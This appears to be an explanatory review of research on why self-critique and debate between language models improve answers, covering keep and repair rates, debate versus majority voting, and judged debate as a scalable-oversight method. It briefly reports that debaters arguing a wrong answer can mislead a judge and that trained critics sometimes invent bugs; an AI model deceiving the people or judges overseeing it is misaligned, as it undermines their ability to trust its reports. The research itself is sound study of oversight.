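# Why debate and self-critique improve language model outputs, and whether one theory explains the gains

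## What the methods are and why their gains need explaining

By default, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, gives the user the first complete answer it writes. Challenge-based methods add a step before an answer is accepted. The model criticises and rewrites its own draft, several models compare and revise their answers, or two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. These methods often produce better answers than a single attempt does.

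Researchers disagree about why these methods help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) notes that even the theorems seem to support different conclusions. One analysis treats debate as Bayesian inference, the updating of beliefs on evidence, and proves that the models converge on the truth if the debate starts from a correct seed. Another assumes identical models that exchange information evenly, and finds that on average their beliefs move no closer to the truth.

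### Three procedures on one question

In one school arithmetic problem, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The task is to find the total number of gems. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595.

In self-critique, one model drafts an answer, critiques it and revises it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) does this with three prompts. The first asks for a draft; suppose the model answers 225. The second supplies the question and the draft and asks for feedback that names the faulty passage and proposes a concrete change. A useful critique of 225 would point out that the draft never subtracted 35 from 175. The third supplies the question, the draft and the feedback, and asks for a revision. The feedback and revision steps then repeat, with earlier drafts and comments still in the prompt, until the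 model finds nothing to fix or reaches the limit, which was four rounds in *Self-Refine*. Critic prompts can be elaborate. The one in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) casts the model as a "strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic", tells it not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, and forbids it to write a new answer.

Consensus debate uses several models, usually copies of one. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) first have each copy answer alone. A program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response. Most of their experiments ran three copies for two rounds. They also printed a run on the gem problem with two copies. One got 595 in its first answer. The other introduced an unknown for the rubies, got the emeralds wrong, and reached 225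 by trial and error. After reading the first copy's solution, it adopted the correct count of 140 rubies, got the emeralds wrong again, and answered 560. One exchange later, both copies gave 595. The transcript is ambiguous because the step to 560 looks like real reworking, while the step to 595 is just a statement of agreement with the other copy. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three common ways to reach a single final answer: taking a majority vote, using a judge, or continuing until all the models agree.

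Judged debate is the oldest of the three procedures and had a different purpose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks one side to win and the other to lose. With the gems, one debater defends 595 and the other 225. Whoever defends 225 must at some point claim that there are 40 rubies, or something equally false, and the opponent can quote "35 fewer rubies than diamonds". The judge then has to check only one subtraction instead of solving the problem. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that experiments must settle where it holds.

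Later experiments changed the details. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) assigns each debater an answer to defend, has both write at the same time for three rounds, limits the transcript to 900 words, and uses both people and language models as judges.

### Baselines and outcomes

The simplest baseline for measuring a gain is a single answer from the same model, but this comparison favors debate too much. Three copies debating over two rounds make six model calls, and extra calls may help even if the copies never read one another's answers. Majority voting is a stricter baseline, which draws several independent answers and returns the most frequent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE* that every consensus debate already produces the opening answers needed for a vote, so voting on them always takes less compute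 than the full debate.

Judged debate needs other baselines. One is the judge's unaided answer. The usual one is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge may question it. Khan and colleagues run every consultancy twice, once for each answer, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, do the same and concede that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat.

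The procedures also have different goals, which the literature often conflates. Self-critique and consensus debate are meant to raise answer accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, while judged debate is meant to raise judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. When the experimenter assigns the sides, half of the debaters' answers are wrong by design, so the debate does not improve them.

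A further outcome is training reward, where the judge's verdict becomes a score that teaches a model what to write. Irving and colleagues originally planned to use debate this way, running debates during training and then letting the model answer without them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate as a source of such scores. A highly accurate judge can still give a poor reward, because if its few mistakes fall on errors the model already favours, training reinforces those errors. Kenton and colleagues raise this concern and say that their own experiments, which measure verdicts without training any models, give no direct evidence on debate as a training method.

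### Where the critique gets its information

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes every refinement procedure with three parts: a generator that writes the draft, a source of information about the draft, and a refiner that rewrites it. How well refinement works depends heavily on the source. A compiler can report that a program fails, on which line, and with what type of error. A test result, a retrieved document or a comment from a different model can also add information that the first model did not have. A model that rereads its own draft gets no such outside information.

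Madaan and colleagues found that self-critique barely helped on mathematics problems. It raised GPT-4's score from 92.9% to 93.1% and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. On 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose above five points. These models are from 2023, but the reason for the failure is general, since a reviser can improve little without a way to tell which drafts are wrong.

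Consensus debate is harder to classify because each agent reads text it did not write. But if the other agents are copies with the same prompt, that text comes from the same model and prompt as its own. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) says such copies can point out overlooked details, offset a bias that comes from an assigned role, and average out random variation. They cannot supply a missing source. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) similarly describes deliberation over shared evidence as mainly reweighting or revising answers. This reasoning does not cover copies that hold different documents or models with different training.

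### The keep rate and the repair rate

Whatever the procedure, a round of challenge can change accuracy in only two ways. It can spoil a right answer or fix a wrong one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, turn this into an identity:

$$\text{new accuracy} = \text{old accuracy} \times \text{keep rate} + (1 - \text{old accuracy}) \times \text{repair rate}$$

The keep rate is the probability that an answer that was right before the round is still right after it. The repair rate is the probability that an answer that was wrong before the round is right after it. (Yang and colleagues call them the confidence level and the critique score; *Correction and Corruption* (2026) works with a correction rate and a corruption rate, the latter being one minus the keep rate.)

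Suppose a model starts at 0.70, keeps 0.95 of its right answers and repairs 0.20 of its wrong ones. Then

$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.665 + 0.060 = 0.725.$$

In a thousand questions, the round spoils 35 answers and repairs 60. With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 0.90, the round spoils 45 answers and repairs 20, so accuracy falls to 0.875. The break-even starting accuracy is the repair rate divided by the sum of the repair and spoiling rates, here 0.20/0.25, or 0.80. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the same threshold for a round of consensus debate, assuming for simplicity that an agent's chance of switching does not depend on how many of the others are right. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) concludes that when a model already answers most questions correctly, even a small spoiling rate can cancel the gains from a much larger repair rate.

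Yang and colleagues showed the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama3-8B, a small model, kept 91.7% of its right answers and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers, but it had few wrong ones and corrected only 23.9% of them, so its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

The identity holds by arithmetic, so it doesn't explain the gains by itself. An explanation has to show what determines both the repair rate and the keep rate. These rates are not fixed for a given model. Llama3-8B's repair rate was 44.9% on GSM8K but only 13.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Changing the wording of the prompt also changes the rates, usually in opposite directions. When Yang and colleagues replaced a neutral request to answer again with a prompt that urged the same model to look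 for errors, its average repair rate over three tests rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, and its keep rate fell from 90.9% to 67.8%.

### Why a gain is puzzling at all

Llama3-8B gained seven points without any outside information. There is a respectable argument that this should be impossible.

The argument uses mutual information, written $I(Y;X)$, which measures how much knowing $X$ reduces one's uncertainty about $Y$. Let $Y$ be the correct answer. Let $C$ be everything the model has to go on: its input, its earlier reasoning, and whatever training left in its weights. Let $M$ be any text that the model derives from $C$, such as a critique, a second draft or a message to a copy of itself. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, gives

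$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C).$$

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to messages between agents and conclude that the best possible guess from $C$ is wrong no more often than the best possible guess from $M$. This is because anyone who holds $C$ could generate $M$ by the same process and then apply whatever rule a reader of $M$ would apply. Random sampling does not help, because the randomness carries no information about $Y$. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a matching result for whole debates. If the agents' private evidence adds no information about the answer beyond their shared prompt, then the transcript adds none either, whatever the protocol or number of rounds.

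The argument leaves room for gains because the inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which language models don't have. In the gem problem, the question fully determines the answer, so an ideal reader would be certain that it is 595. The model that answered 225 had all the information it needed but failed to do the sum.

This is an old puzzle about applying information theory to computing. Abramsky (2014), in *Two Puzzles About Computation*, asks why anyone computes if not to gain information, and recalls a physicist who objected that Shannon's theory forbids information to increase. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which carries the same information as its plain text for a reader with infinite computing power, but which anyone else must decrypt before they can use it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*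 (2026) also traces the paradox to the assumption that the observer has no computational limits.

So the inequality allows gains from self-critique and from debate among copies, but it restricts where they can come from. Extra computation can extract an answer that the prompt and the weights already determine, and exchanging messages is one way to use that computation. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi stresses, the theorem does not settle whether it is a better way than voting. Tran and Kiela add that a model may use a long or cluttered prompt badly, in which case well-organised messages could give it more usable information than it gets from the prompt by itself. But if answering a question requires a date that appears in neither the prompt nor the weights, no number of rounds will recover it.

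For judged debate, the comparison has to start with what the judge knows. According to *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), arguments can inform a judge if they carry information about the answer that the judge doesn't already have. Khan and colleagues' debaters have read a story that the judge has not, so they could help by passing on information from it. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics and logic tasks, the judge sees the same question as the debaters, so how the debaters could help still needs explaining.

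It also arises in training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that a model can learn from its own outputs because training can "sharpen" it towards responses it already rates highly. The amount a model can learn this way seems to be limited. When Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran one such self-training method for fifteen rounds, their measure of new information in the model's data reached zero at the third round, and accuracy peaked at the fourth and later declined.

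There are five competing explanations of what the useful computation or information is. The first is that the gains come from drawing many answers and voting, and that exchanging arguments adds little. The second is that a model is better at judging answers than at producing them, which is called a generation-verification gap, so a critique can catch errors in the draft. The third is that the gains come from the variety of the participants, since different models know different things and make different errors. Fourth, Irving and colleagues expected the contest itself to favour true claims, because a false claim gives an opponent something to attack. The fifth is that dialogue brings out abilities that a model has but doesn't use in a monologue.

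## The experiments that first showed gains

Much of the evidence for these explanations comes from five experiments published between 2022 and 2024. The models they tested are several generations old, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The designs still matter because, in each experiment, the method that used debate or self-critique also differed from its baseline in other ways.

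### Better answers

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and compared it with one ordinary answer from the same model. Scores rose by about 20 points on average, but the gains varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 made 27.3% of slow programs faster on its first try and 36.0% after self-critique. Its score for writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts rose from 15 to 45. Scores in mathematics barely changed.

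GPT-4's largest gain was in dialogue, from 25.4% to 74.6%. For every model, the two dialogue figures add up to 100, so they seem to be each side's share of wins in a head-to-head comparison. If so, the 49-point gain means that graders preferred the revised reply about three times in four. Some of the graders were the paper's authors, who did not know which method had produced each reply. GPT-4 was also a grader.

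To separate the effect of critique from that of a second attempt, Madaan and colleagues had models revise their answers without feedback. On a task that asks for a good acronym for a title, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 with its first answer, 48.0 after revising without feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback and 56.4 with specific feedback. Revising without feedback therefore produced more than two fifths of the full gain. But on rewriting a positive review as a negative one, or the reverse, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback and 0 without any.

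They also had ChatGPT write four separate answers, and human graders preferred the refined answer to all four. This reasonably controls for the number of drafts, but not for the prompts. The feedback prompts included worked examples of useful feedback. For acronyms, the feedback scored pronunciation, spelling, relation to the title and positive connotation, and the prompt for the GPT-4 grader listed the same four criteria. Part of the gain may have come from telling the model what a grader would look for, which a better first prompt could also have done.

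In mathematics, the feedback was the weak point. Even when an outside source flagged wrong answers, the detailed results show gains of only 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and less than one for GPT-4. The main text gives gains of five points or more. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed attempts at mathematics and code. The feedback mislocated the error in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In only 6% did the model apply a good suggestion incorrectly.

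Du and colleagues tested consensus debate against tougher baselines. They compared it not only with a single answer from GPT-3.5 but also with self-critique and, on some tasks, a majority vote. The table gives percentage scores for five of their six tasks.

| Task | Single answer | Self-critique | Majority vote | Consensus debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
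| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | not run | 73.8 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | not run | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | not run | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest on every task, including the sixth, choosing strong chess moves. Its lead over voting was large in arithmetic, but in school mathematics it was four questions out of a hundred, about the size of the reported margin of error. The vote also seems to have counted only one answer from each of the three copies of the model. If so, debate made twice as many model calls, with longer prompts. Du and colleagues acknowledge that debate uses more computation, but they did not give voting the same amount.

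They left voting out of the factual tasks because the answers there are hard to compare. That is a fair reason for biographies, but MMLU is multiple choice, so they could easily have counted votes on it. Without that baseline, these figures don't show how much of the seven-point gain on MMLU came from the debate.

In some debates every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which a vote on the opening answers could not have achieved. Du and colleagues print examples of this but don't say how often it happened, and they also print debates that settled on a wrong answer. In a small side experiment, they paired ChatGPT with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 20 school mathematics problems. Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14, and together they solved 17. This suggests that different models may help each other, but the pair solved only three more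 problems than ChatGPT did alone.

### Better judgements

The other three experiments tested whether critique helps someone else assess an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. Paid reviewers then listed all the flaws they could find, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. They listed about 50% more flaws when they had the critiques.

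Reviewers might have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote the summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so false alarms do not account for the increase.

The comparison does not show why the critiques helped. The instructions told reviewers to read only as much of the source text as they needed, while the model had the whole text in its prompt, so its critiques may have pointed out things in passages the reviewers skipped. No group received critiques from a second person, so the experiment also cannot separate the value of a model's critique from the value of having any second reader.

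Saunders and colleagues ran a second test in which the models rewrote their own summaries, and this time accounted for computation. Rewriting after a critique beat rewriting without one only if the model first wrote several critiques and chose the best. With roughly equal computation, this did about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best. Writing eight rewrites without critiques and keeping the best appeared to work better than either.

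Two years later McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs and described each one, so that critiques could be checked against known errors. They then rated critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On programs with naturally occurring errors, they preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program.

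CriticGPT had advantages that had little to do with understanding code. Its standard version generated 28 candidate critiques per program, and a scoring model chose among them, with a bonus for those that covered more points. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include invented ones. They think people did worse mainly because their reviews were short, and less because they lacked knowledge or the bugs were difficult. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

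In the same work, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% seems to come from an unfiltered set. The difference therefore combines the benefits of selecting suspicious answers and explaining what is wrong with them.

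McAleese and colleagues did not train a new assistant on the improved ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, and noted that critics could introduce consistent biases.

Khan and colleagues tested debate before a judge who could not see the story being discussed. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The judge then chose between two answers, and the percentages of correct choices are given below.

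| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

The language model did no better than chance without help, and it scored 92.5% when it could read the story. The human scores come from a final test of 47 questions.

Word limits gave the judge the same amount of text in debate and consultancy, so length cannot explain the 22-point gap between them for the model judge. The comparison with an unaided judge is much less informative, since that judge knew nothing about the story. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the original. The model judge's accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations. It rose above its level in normal debate when they kept only the quotations, because the arguments had made it easier for the debater with the wrong answer to mislead the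 judge.

Extra rounds did not help either. Model judges did best after one or two of a possible six rounds, and in the first round neither debater has seen what the other wrote. So the advantage over consultancy may come more from hearing evidence for both answers than from rebuttal. But the judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did. This is what one would expect if debate favors the truth. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because adding an opponent also adds the opponent's evidence.

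### Critique in later systems

Several later attempts to reproduce self-correction without outside information failed. Critique steps still became common in strong systems, especially in mathematics, where a proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty reasoning.

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model draft and improve a proof, then separately prompted it to list the proof's errors and gaps. The model revised the proof using the list, and the cycle repeated. The system accepted a proof only after five clean reviews. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had tested the same models by having each write 32 solutions and submit the one it rated best. The models scored 31.6%,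 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively.

That is a much stronger baseline than a single answer, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the critique. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) for thinking per request, and Huang and Yang saw it use nearly all of them on the first draft. Each later step gave it that many again. They also wrote new prompts that stressed rigour, and ran the whole procedure an unspecified number of times. MathArena did confirm that the full method works. On a 2025 competition for university students, Gemini scored 94.5% with it and 57.7% without it.

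In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built critique into training. They noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to rate it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. So they trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored, and used another model to check that the flaws the verifier reported were real. They then trained the proof-writing model with rewards for good proofs and for accurate assessments of its own work.

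The resulting model's proofs improved with more chances to revise, up to eight attempts in all. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For this it used a large search that began with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and ran for up to 16 rounds of revision. Shao and colleagues did not report what the same computation would have achieved without critiques. The model had also learned to criticise partly from mathematicians' judgements, an advantage the prompted models of 2023 lacked.

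By late 2026 this way of working was common. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes mathematical agents as increasingly designed to write, critique and revise proofs repeatedly. Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The agents also checked one another's statements, which was useful because Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that a statement means what its writer intended.

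In some of these systems the critic mostly serves as a filter. In *QED* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, a verifier built on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts later accepted all 17. That is a good record, but a sample of 17 is still compatible with a false-acceptance rate of about one in six, and the result doesn't show how many sound proofs the verifier rejected. Filtering matters more as systems produce more text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) warns that a weak verifier ruins a large run, because false lemmas accumulate in the agents' shared store of results.

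### The confounds

Each of these experiments changed several things at once. The explanations differ over which of the changes below did the work.

- The challenge-based method often produces more samples. Consensus debate yields several answers to choose from, Khan and colleagues' debaters picked the best of 16 arguments, and CriticGPT searched 28 critiques. If this is what matters, voting or picking the best of many should do as well at the same cost.
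- It spends more tokens. A model that ran out of room on its first attempt can finish the job on its second, whatever the critique says.
- Its prompts may be better. A request for feedback can include worked examples, an instruction to be rigorous, or the grader's own criteria. Such prompts may bring out abilities that the model already had.
- The critic may have had special training. CriticGPT and DeepSeekMath-V2 both learned from human ratings of critiques, which could widen the gap between judging answers and producing them.
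- It may supply information that the judge or reviser lacked, such as quotations from a hidden story, a passage that a reviewer skipped, or what a different model knows.
- An opponent brings evidence for the other answer as well as a reason to attack false claims. A comparison with one-sided consultancy changes both together, so it cannot show that the contest itself favours the truth.

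## The view that the gains come from drawing many answers and voting

Consensus debate may outperform a single answer partly because it provides several opening answers to vote on. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that this explains most of the gain. They compared debates with a vote on the opening answers and built a mathematical model in which exchanging answers does not, on average, make any participant more accurate.

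### The experiment

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of one small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks. The standard debate followed Du and colleagues' design, in which every copy reads all the others' answers. In a sparse debate, each copy read only some of the others' answers, and in a centralised debate, a single copy gathered the answers and wrote the update. Debates ran for two, three or five rounds.

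The best debates lasted two rounds. The standard version did better for Qwen, and the sparse version did better for Llama. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with these debates, with a single answer, and with a vote on five opening answers.

| Benchmark | Qwen: single | Qwen: debate | Qwen: vote | Llama: single | Llama: debate | Llama: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
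| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| Which reply people preferred | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
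| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

The comparison favours debate because it uses the best of nine debate versions, picked after seeing the scores. Two rounds of debate also take 15 model calls, while the vote takes 5. Voting still had the higher average for both models.

With Llama, voting beat debate on six of the seven benchmarks. With Qwen, voting's advantage depends on an arithmetic test of only 100 questions, where voting led by 23 points and debate did worse than a single answer. On the five benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen's debates scored about a point higher than voting on average.

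Scoring details can also reverse the result. Du and colleagues used a program to extract the final answer from free text, and such programs sometimes miss a correct answer and mark it wrong. Choi and colleagues instead told the models to write the final answer in a fixed format. On GSM8K with Qwen, debate beats voting by 75.3% to 67.0% under the older method but trails it by 88.7% to 94.0% with the fixed format. Some of the lead over voting that Du and colleagues reported may therefore have come from debate making answers easier for the program to find.

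With stronger models, voting and debate performed about equally well. Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K with voting and at best 94.0% with debate. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods differed by at most about 1.5 points on each of four benchmarks. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) also found that debate tied with voting or lost to it at an equal budget across 23 small models.

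### Belief as a set of counts

In the mathematical model, an agent's belief about a question is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws a set of answer probabilities from this distribution, then uses them to draw an answer. After each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it has read, including its own. This closely resembles Pólya's urn, a random process in which someone draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour.

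Let $S$ be the agent's total count, $p$ the share of it on the right answer, and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If each of those answers is right with probability $p$, the agent expects to read $np$ right ones, and its expected belief after the round is

$$\frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p.$$

Belief in the right answer is therefore a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

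If an agent with counts (3, 2) reads five answers, each right with probability 0.6, it expects three to be right, so its expected belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), still 0.6. Its belief can still change in a particular debate, rising to 0.8 if all five answers are right and falling to 0.3 if none is. In terms of the earlier identity, the keep rate is 0.64 and the repair rate is 0.54. The round therefore spoils 0.6 × 0.36 of the answers and repairs 0.4 × 0.54 of them, both equal to 0.216.

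A vote on the same five answers does better, because it is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.683.$$

With 25 voters, the vote's chance of success is about 0.85, and with 101 it is about 0.98. Choi and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this chance, but with two possible answers and these probabilities it applies only above 50 voters, so the exact sum is more useful for five.

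The martingale theorem describes one agent's belief, but a debate usually ends in a vote, so the theorem does not directly compare debating with voting. We can make that comparison with the same numbers. After one round, all five agents hold identical counts, somewhere between (3, 7) and (8, 2). If they answer again and vote, the chance of a right result, averaged over the possible rounds, is 0.667, slightly below the 0.683 for voting on the opening answers. The chance is lower because an unlucky set of opening answers pulls all five agents toward the wrong answer.

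### When voting fails

Voting favours the most likely answer, whether or not it is right. With many voters, a probability of 0.4 is enough for the right answer to win if two wrong answers have 0.3 each. But if the agents' counts are (2, 3), the wrong answer is more likely. A five-way vote is then right with probability 0.317, compared with 0.4 for a single agent, and adding voters lowers the probability further.

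Shared errors also weaken a vote. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, bound the chance of a wrong vote using an effective number of voters,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where $N$ is the actual number and $\rho$ measures how strongly the agents' answers are correlated. With five agents and $\rho = 0.5$, the vote is worth fewer than two independent voters. With $\rho = 0.2$, no number of agents is worth more than five.

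When copies of a model answer the same prompt separately, their answers to any given question are independent draws. But the copies share the model's bias toward certain answers, so they tend to make the same errors on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. Debate adds further correlation because the copies read the same messages. Liu and colleagues give this added correlation as one reason why debates often improve for a round or two and then decline.

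When a vote picks a wrong answer, one of the other answers is often right. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made agents by adding small random changes to a model's weights, and chose groups of four meant to complement one another. In one such group, built from Qwen3-4B, a vote on the opening answers was right on 72.3% of 300 academic questions, but at least one agent was right on 84.0%. Some of those right answers were presumably lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. After five rounds of debate, the vote was right on 76.3%, but the share of questions with any right answer among the four had fallen to the same 76.3%, because the agents had adopted some of the right minority answers and abandoned the rest.

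Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a right answer. They froze each agent's answer once it was right, which requires the answer key. Qwen's average score rose to about 83%, compared with 76.9% for voting, though freezing answers also preserves lucky guesses. Two other versions used the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one, agents kept their answer if it matched the majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both versions beat ordinary debate but reached at most 76.3%, so making debate more like voting brought its score close to that of voting but not above it.

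### What the proof assumes

Choi and colleagues call their update Bayesian, but their agents learn which answers their peers tend to give, not which answer is true. An agent that was trying to infer the truth, and knew that its peers were usually right, would side with the majority of the five answers. Its probability of being right would rise from 0.6 to 0.683, so the martingale property would no longer hold. (*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes a rival Bayesian account that does treat debate as inference about something hidden.) This change would not undermine the case for voting, because the agent would only be computing the majority vote itself. To do better than a vote, agents have to get something from the exchange besides a count of the answers.

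Liu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this view. In an ordinary debate among copies of Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, agents corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, so the average agent's accuracy rose by 2.0 points. The accuracy of the group's vote rose by only 0.1 points. Individual agents can improve a good deal by switching to the answer that already has the most votes, but this doesn't change the group's answer.

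The counting agents also never examine an argument, whereas real models do respond to reasons. Zhao and colleagues showed this using saved debates in which some opening answers were right and others wrong. They removed every stated answer from the agents' reasoning, then showed one agent either a correct argument or an incorrect one of equal length. In both models tested, and on both benchmarks, the agent favoured the right answer more after the correct argument. For OLMo3-7B, a small open model, the odds of the right answer were seven or eight times higher after a correct argument than after an incorrect one.

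Pure counting doesn't easily explain this result, unless the agents could infer the missing answers and count those. But the result doesn't show that agents favour the truth, because an agent that believed whatever it last read would pass the same test. Showing that would require evidence that correct arguments persuade agents more than incorrect ones do. Zhao and colleagues found that three messages supporting the right answer doubled accuracy, from about 33% to 66%, but this doesn't show that agents favour the truth either, because agents that only counted answers would also have improved.

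Their comparison of accuracy before and after discussion is better evidence. At every round, they chose a final answer from the agents' answers in the same way, by a vote followed by a judge. Averaged over four groups and five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 76.5% on the opening answers to 78.5% after three rounds, so discussion added two points to what the vote and judge achieved without it. The benefit varied by model. Qwen2.5-3B gained nothing over its opening vote, as the martingale model would predict, while the newer Qwen3-4B improved on its opening vote and kept that gain across rounds. On one mathematics benchmark, debate lowered the accuracy of all four groups built from OLMo3-7B, even though they had correct minority answers to recover.

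Choi and colleagues tested their theorem by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents. It often barely changed. Qwen's accuracy on HellaSwag, for example, stayed between 78.7% and 79.0% for five rounds. But Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, and Llama's accuracy on arithmetic rose six points between the first and second rounds. In a more direct test, they repeated the next round five times from the same starting point and found changes of at most 2.3 points on formal logic.

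The five-round series also seems to start after the first exchange, since its opening values don't match the accuracy of single answers. Qwen's single answers in arithmetic were right 81.4% of the time, but the series begins at 54.0%. If that reading is correct, the first exchange lowered the average agent's accuracy by 27 points, and the test of the theorem didn't include that exchange. Much of voting's lead for Qwen would then come from debate making arithmetic answers worse, which a theorem about neutral exchange does not explain.

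The theorem also requires an agent's neighbours to be, on average, as reliable as the agent itself. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. So does an agent that reads only its own answers, which means self-critique should also leave accuracy unchanged on average. Yang and colleagues' seven-point gain for Llama3-8B is a counterexample, and it shows how much the counting model leaves out by equating rereading an answer with counting it again.

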